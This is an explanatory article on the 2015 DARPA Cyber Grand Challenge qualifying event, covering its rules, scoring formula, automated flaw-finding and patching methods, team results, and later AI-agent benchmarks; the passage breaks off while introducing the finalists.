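# The DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge Qualifying Event of June 2015 and the Choice of Its Seven Finalists

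## The contest and the task given to the machines

The Cyber Grand Challenge Qualifying Event was a 24-hour online computer security contest that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held on 3 and 4 June 2015. Each of 28 teams entered its own cyber reasoning system, meaning hardware and software that finds and repairs flaws in other programs without human help. DARPA gave every system the same 131 flawed programs. Seven teams went on to a live final in Las Vegas in August 2016.

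### Purpose and format

DARPA announced the Cyber Grand Challenge on 22 October 2013 to speed up the defence of software. In the announcement, included in a set of contest papers (DARPA, 2014), the programme manager Mike Walker said that patching a newly discovered flaw took days. Finding the flaw could take far longer. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014), skilled analysts often spent weeks or months on one problem. Automated tools already helped them, but a person still had to choose the tools, interpret the output and write the repair. DARPA wanted a machine to do all of this on software that nobody outside the contest had seen before. Walker hoped the contest would do for automated software defence what DARPA's earlier driverless vehicle races had done for self-driving cars.

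The format came from capture the flag, a hacking game in which organisers hand out software with hidden flaws and players find the flaws, attack through them and defend against them. Walker argued for borrowing it in slides of November 2013, partly because it solved a problem of judging. Turing and Rice had shown that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves correctly, so a jury has no general way to determine whether software is secure. Capture the flag avoids this problem by setting the players' work against each other, so that the jury only has to see whether an attack gets through a defence. The game also used small invented programs that still posed the difficulties of real ones, which Walker summed up as "Authentic Skills, Synthetic Software".

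Walker also argued from the history of computer chess. The first all-computer tournament took place in 1970, when chess programs were weak by expert standards. He credited the next seven years of regular, measurable competition with a burst of new techniques, including opening books and endgame databases. By 1977 a program had beaten a grandmaster, and later development led to Deep Blue. Walker asked whether a tournament could spur similar progress in program analysis.

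The qualifying event included only part of the game. Legitimate Business Syndicate, which organised the human contest at the DEF CON hacker conference, likened the qualifier in its *cgc glossary* to a puzzle-style event, because the teams saw only the organisers' programs. The finalists' machines would attack one another over a live network in 2016, but no system did so in the qualifier.

### Finding and repairing flaws by machine

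Fuzzing is the simpler of the two main ways to find a flaw automatically. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and records which ones make it fail. Bianchi (2015), in *A Dozen Years of Shellphish*, a talk about one of the competing teams, illustrated the method with a toy program that prints "You win!" if the user enters a number of at least 10 and less than 100. A fuzzer that tries 1, 2, 3 and so on succeeds on the tenth attempt. If the program instead accepts only 123456789012, the same fuzzer needs more than a hundred billion attempts. Practical fuzzers search less blindly, but a test for one exact value remains hard for them to pass.

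Symbolic execution handles that case well. The analyser treats the input as an unknown, x, and steps through the program's instructions. Wherever the program branches, the analyser follows both branches and records the condition for each, such as x ≥ 10 and x < 10. The path to "You win!" requires x ≥ 10 and x < 100, and a solver then finds a number that meets both conditions, such as 99. The solver can find a twelve-digit number as easily as a two-digit one. But the number of paths can double at every branch, so a program of ordinary size soon has more paths than any computer can follow.

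Repair was awkward because the teams had only compiled code. A programmer with the source code could correct a line and recompile the program. The machines had to change processor instructions directly, and because these refer to one another by address, inserting new ones can break references elsewhere. DARPA left the method of repair to the teams. A patching tool could overwrite instructions in place, divert execution to new code at the end of the file, or take the whole program apart and reassemble it. It could apply a point patch, which corrects one known flaw, or a generic patch, which adds checks throughout the program to block a whole class of flaws, including ones the system never found.

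### From 104 teams to 28

Teams could enter on a funded track or an open track. On the funded track, which DARPA called the proposal track, organisations applied for contracts. DARPA expected to pay $750,000 for each of two twelve-month phases and took a licence to use the resulting technology for government purposes. Seven organisations won contracts: ForAllSecure, GrammaTech, Lekkertech, SIFT, SRI, Trail of Bits and the University of California, Berkeley. Everyone else entered the open track at their own expense and kept all rights in their software. Team members could have any nationality, though the entrant of record had to be a US citizen, permanent resident or organisation. Both tracks had the same programs and scoring.

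When DARPA opened the contest on 3 June 2014, 35 teams had registered, according to its *Cyber Grand Challenge Announces 1st Group of Teams* (2014). The number grew to 104 by the end of the year, and 28 of those teams took part in the qualifying event. DARPA (2015) wrote that these 28 "made it through" two dry runs, and The Verge reported that the dry runs had "narrowed the field". Both phrases suggest that the dry runs were knockout rounds.

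The rules suggest otherwise, because a team could compete in June without having taken part in both dry runs. DARPA made the dry runs optional and promised that success in them would not count. It also let teams complete the second part of their application as late as 26 February 2015, though anyone who filed after 2 November 2014 would miss the first dry run for lack of time. The most likely explanation is that most of the missing 76 teams dropped out, either by not completing the application or by not having a working system in time. DARPA's announcement gives no reasons and no breakdown. The DEF CON organisers, like DARPA, counted 28 teams. Bianchi's talk put the field at about 70, which matches neither of DARPA's figures.

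The first dry run took place on 2 December 2014. The second almost certainly took place on 16 April 2015, the date given in DARPA's *Event FAQ*, the page on which the agency answered questions during each round. The rules of November 2014 gave a tentative date of 6 April, but DARPA still described the run as upcoming on 10 April, in an entry in its *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016).

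The runs were rehearsals for both the teams and DARPA. Teams received a smaller bundle in the same format and could look up their own scores afterwards. For the first run, DARPA published only the names of the top seven teams. After that run, the team FuzzBomb reported a scoring system error that had inflated the scores of several patches, and DARPA corrected it.

### The twenty-four hours

From 29 May, DARPA let teams download the programs as a single encrypted file, so that nobody's start depended on the speed of their internet connection. Teams could use a checksum to check that their copy was intact. Uploads stayed closed until noon Eastern time on 3 June, when the contest began and teams could open the file with a key that DARPA posted on its event page. The key was a sentence about what separates winners from losers among chess grandmasters, followed by a string of digits and letters.

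DARPA gave the teams 131 compiled programs without source code. For some of them, it added recordings of network traffic between the program and a service poller, a test client that uses the program normally. A fuzzer could use this traffic as valid starting inputs, and a patching system could use it as examples of answers that a repaired program still had to produce. DARPA warned that the recordings might be incomplete and that teams should expect missing packets.

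Five of the programs DARPA supplied were purely diagnostic and did not count toward the ranking. DARPA published an encrypted list of them before the start so that it could later prove it had not chosen them after seeing the results. The systems could not tell which five they were, and DARPA advised teams to attempt every program.

The analysis ran on each team's own hardware, wherever that stood. For each program a system could return two things:

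- a replacement binary, the patched version of the program;
- a proof of vulnerability, an input that demonstrates a flaw, in the form of a list of messages to send and receive.

In this round, a proof only had to crash the original program in a way typical of memory corruption, such as by making it try to use memory it did not own. DARPA stated that it was not trying to show that every such crash would let an attacker take control.

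Systems could upload any number of times until noon on 4 June, but only the latest valid submission for each program counted. A system could therefore send a quick generic patch in the first hour and replace it later. It had to judge for itself whether the new patch was better, because DARPA could not begin scoring until all the submissions were in. Scores depended partly on how well each team's patches blocked other teams' proofs.

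DARPA compared the workload with that of human contests, in which experts typically get about 10 programs and 48 hours. In the qualifying event, a machine that took the programs one at a time would have had about eleven minutes for each. Parallel computing made the time limit less of a problem, but it was unclear whether the systems could handle so much unfamiliar software at all.

### DECREE

The programs ran on DECREE, a minimal operating system that DARPA had built on top of Linux and released in June 2014. It used ordinary 32-bit Intel x86 instructions. It was unusual in having only seven system calls, the requests a program makes for the operating system's services, compared with several hundred in Linux. Bianchi lists the seven: `transmit` and `receive` move data, `fdwait` waits until a connection is ready, `allocate` and `deallocate` obtain and return memory, `random` supplies random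 bytes, and `terminate` ends the program.

Having only seven system calls made the task tractable. A symbolic execution engine can't follow a program into the operating system unless someone has modeled what each system call does. That work is practically endless for a full operating system, but a team could model all seven of DECREE's calls. The programs had no file system or lasting storage, and DECREE started a fresh copy for every connection, so a competing system could test thousands of inputs without one test affecting the next. Random values and timing were almost the only things that could make a crash hard to repeat.

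DECREE was also a safety measure, because its programs ran on no other system and an attack on one of them was useless outside the contest. It also kept teams from preparing their systems with human knowledge of existing software, such as how web servers communicate. *Submitting a Challenge Binary*, DARPA's instructions to the contractors who wrote the programs (in the version for the final event), asked for network services that mirrored real tasks, such as file transfer or remote login, but banned real protocols and links to outside libraries. Each system therefore had to work out a program's protocol from its code.

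### A worked example

CADET_00001, one of the first practice programs that DARPA released, reports whether a line of text is a palindrome. A West Point cadet wrote it as his first C program, according to Lunge Technology's *Qualifying Event Style Sample Challenge*, a page from the contest's archive. It contains a buffer overflow, one of the oldest kinds of software flaw. The function that checks the text sets aside 64 bytes for it but reads up to 128.

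Those 64 bytes lie on the stack, the region of memory where a function keeps its temporary data. The return address, which records where the program should continue when the function ends, is a little further along the stack. If a user sends 128 letter A's with no line break, the first 64 fill the buffer and the rest overwrite whatever comes after it, including the return address. When the function ends, the processor reads four of the A's as an address and jumps to a place where the program has no memory, and the program crashes. DARPA accepted this kind of crash as proof.

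The input also has to arrive at the right moment. CADET_00001 sends a greeting before it reads anything. One team told DARPA that its long string crashed the program when somebody typed it by hand but not when the team submitted it as a proof. DARPA explained that the proof was sending the string and closing the connection. If the connection closed before the greeting went out, the program failed to send it and exited normally without reading the string. A proof can reliably avoid this by reading the greeting before it sends the string.

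A symbolic execution engine can find this flaw easily. Bianchi demonstrated this with a few lines of script for angr, a tool his university had developed. The script steps through the program until it reaches a state where the user's input determines the address of the next instruction, then solves for an input that leads there.

A patch must keep anything after the 64th byte away from the rest of the stack. The obvious point patch lowers the limit from 128 to 64 by changing one number in the compiled file. A generic patch might instead keep the limit and check that the return address is intact before each function returns, ending the program cleanly if it is not. Either patch must preserve everything else the program does. For example, CADET_00001 prints "EASTER EGG!" when the text begins with a caret (^), and the replacement must do the same, even if the feature may look pointless.

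Most of the programs the machines received in June were harder than this. One of them, CROMU_00037, is a messaging service whose overflow requires an administrator's password stored in the code and a broadcast message that arrives as the 255th item in the 100th user's inbox. Lunge Technology's *Qualifier Challenge* explains that the user must then leave through the administrator's exit option, because every other exit ends the program before it can use the overwritten return address. Random inputs are very unlikely to produce that sequence.

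### The ban on human help

DARPA required full automation, so no person could help with any "cyber reasoning processes", which covered both studying the programs and writing patches. A team that broke this rule would be disqualified and could face further action under federal law. DARPA said it would check for cheating but kept its methods secret because, it said, publishing them might make them useless.

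Teams still wanted to know what people could do during the event, so DARPA worked through eleven cases. Anyone who had learned something by reasoning about the contents of the bundle could no longer modify the system, because that knowledge was "fruit of the poisonous tree", a phrase from the law of evidence. People could restart crashed servers, unpack the bundle, launch scripts, split up an oversized traffic recording and package the results for upload. They could not find a crash by hand, or use a debugger to make an unreliable proof work and then reprogram the system to produce the better version.

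If a team's system stopped on an unexpected program, an engineer could read the system's code, fix the bug and restart it, but could not examine the program to learn what had caused the trouble. This rule kept human judgement out of the analysis but let people keep the equipment running, which the finalists would not be allowed to do in 2016.

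## How the submissions were scored

The scoring, like the contest, was automatic. With 28 teams and 131 programs, DARPA could receive up to 3,668 replacement binaries, and it had to run each one through at least 1,000 tests of ordinary use and a set of attacks. In *House Rules*, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) describe how they designed scoring that could handle this many binaries. They used only measures that a computer could take without expert judgement. They also wanted the scoring to favour no particular technique, reflect the pressures on real security products, and give teams nothing to gain from collusion.

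### The formula

For each challenge program, DARPA calculated:

score = availability × security × evaluation

A team's total was the sum of these scores. Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured how well the replacement binary still worked. Security measured how well it resisted attack and was either 0 or a number between 1 and 2. Evaluation was 2 if the team supplied a working proof of vulnerability and 1 if it did not.

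Price and colleagues multiplied the terms to signal that a team could not win by excelling at only one part of the task. A zero for availability or security made the whole score for that program zero, whereas adding the terms would have let a system collect points for proofs without repairing anything. Evaluation never fell below 1, because the designers wanted to reward finding flaws while still letting systems that could only patch score points.

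DARPA took public comments on a draft until 14 February 2014 and, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, worked them into the final version. It released that version on 10 March 2014, over a year before the event, and refused later requests to change it.

### Availability

DARPA checked that each replacement program still worked, because a program that did nothing would have been perfectly secure. Each challenge program's author supplied a generator that could produce thousands of test cases, each with messages to send and a check on the answers. The functionality score depended on the share of tests that the replacement passed. In CADET_00001, the palindrome checker, a patch that dropped the "EASTER EGG!" reply would have failed every test that checked for it.

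DARPA then measured how much more the replacement consumed than a reference version of the program. The performance score depended on the largest of three figures:

- the increase in processor time;
- the increase in memory use;
- a quarter of the increase in file size.

DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set*, a guide for teams, explains how to approximate these figures. For processor time, a team added up the time its replacement took over all the tests, divided that sum by the reference version's total, and subtracted 1. A replacement that needed 2.6 seconds where the reference version needed 2.0 had an overhead of 30 percent. The memory figure was the average of two ratios, one for peak memory use and one for minor page faults, which are roughly the times the operating system has to supply the program with another page, or block, of memory.

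An overhead of up to 10 percent did not lower the score. Beyond that the score dropped steeply, reaching zero at 100 percent. Because only a quarter of the file-size increase counted, a file could grow by 40 percent without penalty, and the score fell to zero only when the file reached five times its reference size. DARPA set out the exact curve in a separate scoring document, and its *Cyber Grand Challenge Portal Info* (2014) lists a version dated 7 July 2014.

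Availability was the lower of the functionality and performance scores, so only the worse of the two affected it. Suppose a replacement passed every test but used 8 percent more processor time and 25 percent more memory, and its file was 60 percent larger. The increase in file size counted as only 15 percent, so memory was the worst of the three, and DARPA would have scored the replacement's overhead as 25 percent.

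DARPA told teams in May 2015 that it compared replacements with a version that a human expert had successfully patched, and the guide gives the same baseline. A team therefore lost no points for overhead that an expert's repair would also have added. Price and colleagues instead describe the baseline as the original program.

Teams still found the limits harsh. DARPA counted memory in whole pages, and many of the programs were small, so adding one page to a ten-page program increased its memory use by 10 percent. DARPA kept the rule, answering that human experts had long been skilled at using few pages and that some defensive competitions set absolute limits of 5 percent or less.

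The designers penalized the use of memory and processor time partly for realism and partly because they expected the penalty to discourage generic patches. They wanted systems to correct the flaw itself. Teams could not calculate the penalty exactly because DARPA published the formula but kept its measuring software secret.

### Security

DARPA measured security by attacking the replacements. Some of the attacks came from the author of the challenge program, who had to supply at least one for each flaw planted in it. The rest were the proofs of vulnerability that the competing systems submitted. DARPA calculated a score for each source:

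- the reference score was the share of the author's attacks that the replacement blocked;
- the consensus score was 1 if the replacement blocked every proof from the competing systems, and 0 if even one succeeded.

If the reference score was 0, security was 0. Otherwise:

security = 1 + ½ × (reference + consensus)

The reference score could be a fraction when the author had supplied several attacks. A replacement that blocked one of two attacks would have had a reference score of ½, and its security would have been 1.75 if it withstood all the competitors' proofs and 1.25 if it did not. But in the first dry run, every reference score that DARPA released was either 0 or 1.

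DARPA's December 2013 draft did not have the rule that set security to 0. It gave every replacement a security score of at least 1, so a system could have returned all the programs unchanged and earned at least a point for each. Price and colleagues tested the scoring by asking how a team would fare if it did nothing, only attacked or only defended, and added the rule as a result.

An attack succeeded if it made the program crash in the way DARPA required. This ruled out a common kind of defence, which lets the program crash as long as the attacker cannot take control. For example, a patch for CADET_00001 that detected an overwritten return address had to end the program cleanly. If it instead sent the processor to a harmless but invalid address, the attack still counted.

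Crashes and speed measurements can depend on chance. To make the scores repeatable, DARPA supplied the programs with pseudorandom numbers from a known starting value. It also built equipment to deliver proofs more reliably than the teams' own test tools did.

### What different submissions earned

The table gives the score for one program, assuming full functionality, no performance penalty and, where the patch worked, a reference score of 1.

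| Submission | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect patch and a working proof | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Patch that blocks the author's attacks but falls to a rival's, and a working proof | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Perfect patch alone | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Patch that blocks the author's attacks but falls to a rival's, without a proof | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Working proof alone | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
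| Program returned unchanged | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The formula favoured defence. A system that could patch programs but not attack them could still earn half the maximum score, but one that repaired none would have scored zero even if it crashed every program. DARPA's rules also stated that, to score above zero, a system had to mitigate a flaw in at least one program while keeping some of that program's function.

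A proof doubled the score of a system that could patch. A patch with an availability of 0.5 earned 2 points with a proof, as many as a perfect patch earned without one. If the proof also broke a rival's patch that had withstood everything else, the rival lost a quarter of its score for that program.

No submission could score below zero, so a system risked nothing by sending a doubtful patch for a program it had not otherwise repaired.

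### Guarding against sham teams

The contest was online and open to many entrants, so one competitor could have registered several sham teams to help it. DARPA's rules forbade this, but the designers assumed somebody might try. In May 2015, DARPA answered questions about why the formula was so restrictive by describing three schemes that used sham teams and one that needed none.

The security score did not rise with the number of proofs a replacement blocked because DARPA was concerned that sham teams could hide an agreed marker in their proofs. The cheating team's replacement could then reject any input containing the marker and appear to have blocked many attacks without repairing anything. The all-or-nothing consensus score removed the incentive to do this, because blocking additional proofs added no points and a replacement lost the whole consensus score if a single honest proof got through.

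DARPA was also asked why it did not add competitors' proofs to the author's attacks when it calculated the reference score. The objection had merit because some programs in the first dry run had flaws that none of the author's attacks demonstrated. A system that repaired such a flaw got no credit for it in the reference score, and if it missed the flaws that the author's attacks did exploit, its security score was 0. DARPA still refused to add the proofs because a cheating team could have used sham teams to submit proofs only for flaws it had already patched. Those flaws would then have dominated the security score and made the cheating team look far better than its honest rivals. DARPA tightened its procedures after the first dry run, and this gap in the author's attacks did not recur in the ranking of the second.

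To prevent abuse of the evaluation score as well, DARPA counted only one proof per program and gave credit for it only if it crashed the original program. If DARPA had given credit for every proof, a team acting alone could have overflowed the same buffer thousands of times with different contents, and DARPA would have had to judge subjectively which proofs showed separate flaws. If it had given credit for each rival patch that a proof defeated, sham teams could have planted secret flaws in their replacement programs for a cheating team to pretend to discover.

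Price and colleagues write that they could not give the author's attacks and the competitors' proofs equal weight because of the danger of sham teams. Each accounts for up to half a point in the formula, so the unequal weight comes from the rule that sets security to 0. Only the author's attacks could trigger that rule, and a patch that blocked none of them scored 0 for security no matter how many friendly proofs were submitted.

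Collusion could still have given a competitor a small advantage. A competitor that had found three flaws in a program could submit only one proof, but two sham teams could have submitted the others. Any honest rival that had missed one of the flaws would then have lost its consensus half-point, but no more than that, however many proofs succeeded against it.

### Excluded programs and ties

DARPA left five programs out of the ranking: YAN01_00007 and YAN01_00009 through YAN01_00012. It ignored proofs against them and gave no ranking points for patching them. That left 126 programs, so the highest possible score was 504.

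DARPA had posted the encrypted list on 2 June, the day before the contest, and later published the key in its questions and answers. Anyone could then decrypt the list and see that it named the same five programs. DARPA did not explain what the programs were meant to diagnose.

Ties mattered only around seventh place, the last that could lead to the final. Two teams level in first place would both qualify, and two level in tenth would both miss out. For a tie that included seventh place, DARPA proposed to recalculate the scores of the tied teams in up to six rounds, stopping as soon as the tie was settled:

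1. Ignore file size.
2. Ignore file size and memory use.
3. Ignore performance altogether, so that availability depends only on functionality.
4. Ignore performance and also the proofs of vulnerability.
5. Count only the proofs.
6. Let experts decide.

DARPA had already used this procedure to break a tie in the first dry run. It described this version as non-final and took comments until 26 February 2015. One suggestion was to drop the proofs from the first round to encourage purely defensive systems. DARPA replied that the first four rounds already gave defence more weight. It rejected another suggestion, to rank tied teams by the time of their last submission, because this would have penalised teams abroad with slow connections or an inconvenient time zone.

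## How well the machines found and patched flaws

### The totals

According to The Verge's *DARPA's quest for automated bug-hunters is heating up* (2015), 15 of the 28 systems suffered "catastrophic failures" as soon as the contest began, leaving 13. Lunge Technology's contest archive, which holds submissions from only the top 13 teams, is consistent with this count. DARPA did not mention the failures when it announced the results, and The Verge did not explain what caused them.

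Legitimate Business Syndicate reported that the teams together found flaws in more than 99 of the 131 programs. At a July 2016 press briefing, which Pellerin covered for the Defense Department's news service, Walker said the machines had proved at least one serious flaw in 73 percent of the programs, or about 96. Neither source explains why the figures differ. DARPA announced that the teams had together fixed all 590 flaws known to the contest's developers, and that some systems had secured a program in under an hour.

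The machines fixed every known flaw, even though they had proved none in about a quarter of the programs. They probably did this through generic patching, which can block attacks on flaws that no machine has found. The Verge wrote that at least one team had found every known bug, but DARPA claimed only that the teams had fixed them.

### What the 590 flaws do and do not measure

The combined total of 100 percent counts a flaw as repaired if any system repaired it. Ten systems that each repaired a different tenth of the flaws would get the same total. Walker said that no single competitor came close to fixing them all, and The Verge reported that the best team patched 261, or 44 percent.

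DARPA did not say whether a repaired program still had to work for its flaws to count as fixed. For the program NRFIN_00032, Lunge Technology lists two patches that blocked all of the program author's attacks and every competitor's proof. The patch from the company Trail of Bits scored 0.0 out of a possible 4, and the one from CSDS, a two-person team at the University of Idaho, scored 0.3. Both had perfect security scores, so they must have lost points because the patched programs worked badly or ran too slowly.

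A single program, NRFIN_00026, may also account for almost a third of the 590 flaws. The 12-megabyte program interprets network packets in more than 500 protocols. According to Lunge Technology, it has 180 flaws that the author generated automatically, in addition to its main flaw. All 180 are versions of one mistake, in which the program reads past the end of an array and then tries to run code at an invalid address. These flaws tested whether a machine could repair the same mistake throughout a program.

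The 590 probably includes these flaws, though no source confirms this. DARPA described the 590 as all the flaws its developers knew of, and the programs' authors had to supply an attack for each flaw they planted. The results for this program are consistent with 181 attacks. Trail of Bits blocked 98.9 percent of them and Shellphish 0.6 percent, which would be 179 attacks and one. If the 590 includes these flaws, the other 130 programs had 409 known flaws, about three each. The combined 100 percent would then have depended on CSDS, the only team to block every attack on NRFIN_00026.

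### Trail of Bits' system

Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) describes a system that found and patched many flaws but finished ninth, two places short of the final.

Trail of Bits was a small company with staff in many places, so it rented computers from Amazon. It knew only that there would be more than 100 programs and prepared for a thousand, each with several gigabytes of recorded traffic. It also ran three copies of its system in different Amazon regions in case one region failed. It used 297 rented machines, though 17 would have been enough.

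To find flaws, the system kept a shared pool of inputs for each program. The pool held the smallest set of inputs that together exercised as many of the program's branches as possible. Recorded traffic could provide the first ones. Three tools took inputs from the pool and returned any new ones they generated:

- a fuzzer, which could save a program's state partway through a run and try new inputs from that point;
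- a symbolic execution engine that analysed the original compiled program;
- a second symbolic execution engine that analysed a translation of the program into LLVM code, an intermediate language that compilers use between source code and processor instructions.

Because the tools shared the pool, each could build on the others' progress. Typically, the fuzzer altered recorded traffic, the first symbolic execution engine derived a new input from the result, and the fuzzer altered that input until the program crashed. The system found flaws in 65 programs this way, the second-highest number in the contest.

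For patching, the system also used a tool called mcsema to translate each program into LLVM code, where the patcher could add instructions without correcting every address itself. It added checks that would end the program cleanly if the program tried to access memory it should not, then turned the result back into an executable file.

Trail of Bits built two versions of its patcher. The generic version added a check to every memory access except those it could prove safe. The other version, a form of point patching, started with the access where the system had found a flaw and added checks to nearby accesses that might be unsafe. The company tested both and used only generic patches in the contest. The point patches were slightly faster, but the generic ones also covered flaws the system had missed.

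The system successfully patched 94 programs, at least 29 of them without having found a flaw. It ranked fourth for security. Of the 94 programs, 56 kept all their functions, 30 kept some and 8 did not work. Trail of Bits suspected that errors in the translation caused the damage. The system ranked fifth among the top ten teams by number of fully working patches.

The company's patched programs were slow, however, and it came last among the top ten for performance. Its total score was 21.36, an average of about 0.23 points for each program it patched, whereas a perfect patch earned 2 points even without a proof.

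### The hidden measurements

Trail of Bits had expected a score of 106, which would have put it in second place. DARPA kept its measuring tools secret, so the company had measured the speed and memory use of its patches itself. Its measurements suggested that memory was the main problem, so the company changed the patcher to use less memory, though this took more processor time.

Trail of Bits had measured an overhead of 33 percent for processor time and 69 percent for memory with the worst of its patching methods. DARPA found instead that processor time was the larger overhead, with a median of 76 percent for the company's patches, compared with 28 percent for memory. Trail of Bits had therefore made its patches slower to reduce memory use, which was a much smaller problem than it thought.

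The two sets of figures do not account for the whole gap between 106 and 21.36. Only the worst overhead counted toward the score, and an overhead of 69 percent would have lost nearly as many points as one of 76 percent. But the company's figures were for its worst method, and its system tested several methods to choose the best for each program. The company presumably expected the patches it submitted to have an overhead well below 69 percent.

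Price and colleagues explain that the organisers kept the tools secret partly to stop teams from tailoring their patches to the measurements. Teams had only their dry-run scores to go by. The designers later concluded that the secrecy had caused "too much ambiguity" and led some competitors to model the measurements incorrectly. DARPA measured the number of processor cycles a program used in user space, which leaves out work the operating system does for the program. The designers admit they never stated this clearly.

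Trail of Bits may have made this mistake because its own timings included the operating system's work. A patch hardly changes that work, so the same slowdown would have looked smaller as a percentage. The company does not describe its method in enough detail to confirm this.

Trail of Bits accepted much of the blame. It could have tested its patches in the two dry runs, but its patcher was not fully working until after the second. The company wrote that it would have fixed the slowdown if it had known how bad the problem was. That claim is plausible, but nobody tested it in the contest.

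The secrecy also limited later research. Stortz (2017) complained in an April post to a security mailing list, *Re: DARPA CGC Recap*, that the public data from the 2016 final still lacked the code DARPA had used to measure scores.

### Shellphish's prototype

Shellphish, a hacking team based at the University of California, Santa Barbara, crashed fewer programs than Trail of Bits but reached the final. The team had not applied for DARPA funding because its laboratory was too busy, and a group of students later entered the open track. According to *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), the students built a prototype with only a few weeks to spare. The prototype combined fuzzing with symbolic execution and was so unstable that it "crashed more than the binaries it was supposed to crash".

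Bianchi reported that the prototype "exploited" 44 of the 131 programs, which in this round only meant crashing them. To find flaws, its symbolic execution engine looked for attempts to use memory outside the areas the program owned and for inputs that could control which instruction ran next. The system automatically tested its proposed patches and proofs before submitting them.

Shellphish therefore had 21 fewer programs with proven flaws than Trail of Bits. Neither of its accounts says how many programs it patched or how fast the patches ran, so they do not fully explain why it finished higher. The results for NRFIN_00026, the program with 181 flaws, show how a much weaker patch could earn more points:

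| Team | Author's attacks blocked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CSDS | 100% | 1.78 |
| Shellphish | 0.6% | 1.0 |
| Trail of Bits | 98.9% | 0.76 |

Shellphish scored more than Trail of Bits although it blocked only one attack. Any patch that blocked at least one of the author's attacks received a security score of at least 1, and good availability could then outweigh blocking the rest. Lunge Technology lists no team with a working proof for this program, so the scores imply that Trail of Bits' patch had an availability of only about 0.38. CSDS's patch had about 0.89, which shows that a machine could block every attack on this program with little loss of availability.

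### Point patches and generic patches

A system can write a point patch only for a flaw it has located. This was a serious limitation in the qualifying event, where a program with no successful patch scored zero. Price and colleagues note that teams knew every replacement they submitted would face a working attack. A generic patch gave a system some chance of scoring on programs where it had found no flaw.

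Walker was more impressed by point patches. At the 2016 briefing that Pellerin reported, he said that generic protection slowed a program down, while a point patch fixed a bug quickly but took a lot of expertise to write. He said some machines had written "very effective" point patches in the qualifying event, and that these were among the results his team found most convincing when considering a second year of the contest. He did not say how many such patches there were or which teams produced them.

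The scoring's designers intended the performance penalty to favour point patches. They did not think widespread use of control flow integrity would advance the field. This generic defence checks whether a program is jumping to a permitted place. But after the final event, they concluded that the penalty alone could not make teams use point patches on small programs. Finalists had made room for generic checks by removing filler that the organisers had added to the programs.

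Trail of Bits' low score is weak evidence against generic patching. The company blamed part of the slowdown on translating programs into LLVM code and back. Its point patches went through the same translation, which may be why they were only slightly faster than the generic ones. A tool that added the same checks directly to the compiled program might have lost fewer points.

### What the machines could not handle

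In a question to DARPA after the event, one competitor said that its system had struggled with one-time values, challenge-response exchanges and concurrency. DARPA published the question in December 2015 without naming the team.

A one-time value, or nonce, is a new number that the program generates on each run and the user must send back. An input that crashed the program once contains the old number, so it will fail the next time. Trail of Bits' system could handle this by writing proofs with blanks, which it filled with values from the program's output. In a challenge-response exchange, the user must calculate the reply from what the program sends, so a system must also work out the calculation.

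Some of the contest's programs consisted of several binaries that exchanged messages. Such programs are concurrent, meaning that their parts run at the same time and the result may depend on which acts first. Trail of Bits designed its fuzzer to run these binaries together in one address space.

The programs' size and built-in defences also made the task harder. To reach the main flaw in NRFIN_00026, a system had to follow many indirect calls and pick out one faulty function among many similar ones. The input then had to overflow a buffer without triggering an overflow check the author had added.

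DARPA had not expected the machines to solve everything. It asked the programs' authors for a range of difficulty from "challenging to beyond state-of-the-art", according to its instructions in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*. When the competitor asked whether the same obstacles would appear in the final, DARPA replied that they would, and that it had told authors to make those programs harder.

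### Later tests on the same programs

Shellphish's university laboratory continued to work on its method after the qualifying event. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) presented a system that combined AFL, a widely used fuzzer, with the symbolic execution engine from angr, the university's analysis tool. The system relied mainly on AFL, but when AFL stopped making progress, the engine followed the paths that AFL's inputs had taken and looked for conditions that AFL could not satisfy. It then solved for inputs that met those conditions and returned them to AFL. Because the engine followed only these paths, it avoided much of the growth in paths that limits symbolic execution.

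*Driller* (2016) reports that its system, tested on 126 of the qualifying event's programs, found as many flaws in the same time as the event's top-scoring team. The system combined a fuzzer, AFL, with a symbolic execution engine. AFL got stuck on 41 of the programs, and the engine produced useful new inputs for 13 of those. The combination crashed six programs that neither method could crash alone.

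This was a strong result for a laboratory whose prototype had crashed 44 programs in the contest, but the two tests were not equivalent. The researchers developed Driller after the event, when they already knew what kind of programs DARPA had used. They also tested only whether it could find flaws, not whether it could patch them.

In *'Driller' tool uses AFL*, a discussion that Eißfeldt (2016) started about the paper, AFL's author, Michal Zalewski, wrote that DARPA's programs would not have been his first choice but were "probably a legit benchmark". Success on them did not carry over easily to larger software. Later researchers found this kind of symbolic execution too slow to help much on image libraries such as libjpeg and libpng. Walker had said in MIT Technology Review's *DARPA Hopes Automation Can Create the Perfect Hacker* that it was unclear whether the contest's techniques would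 work on real software.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested AI models on the 2015 programs. The closest comparison is *CyberBinGym* (2026), which tested AI agents on 100 flaws in real software. Like the machines in 2015, the agents had only compiled code, with no description of the flaw. OpenAI's Codex identified and triggered the flaw in 88 percent of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude in 85 percent and Moonshot AI's Kimi in 64 percent. Their success rates for turning the flaws into working exploits were 64 to 79 percentage points lower, but the qualifying event did not require exploits.

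These percentages cannot be compared directly with the 65 programs that Trail of Bits crashed. The agents received both the flawed program and a patched version, so they could compare the two to find the flaw, while the systems in 2015 had only the flawed version. But the agents worked on real software, while DARPA's programs ran on an operating system designed to make analysis easier.

AI agents now also do much of the work for which teams once had to build special-purpose systems. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) describes the systems of 2015 and 2016 as "rigid, highly engineered analysis pipelines". According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI models in vulnerability research, agents can now find and confirm flaws at an expert level without human help, even with models that anyone can download. They can also write patches without help, but only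 models restricted to selected partners have done so at an expert level. The survey found weaker evidence for patching than for finding flaws, and much of the evidence on whether patches work came from the developers themselves.

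## The seven finalists, their money and what followed

DARPA named the seven finalists on 8 July 2015, five weeks after the contest. A high score alone did not earn a place. DARPA's rules set three conditions for an invitation to the final event:

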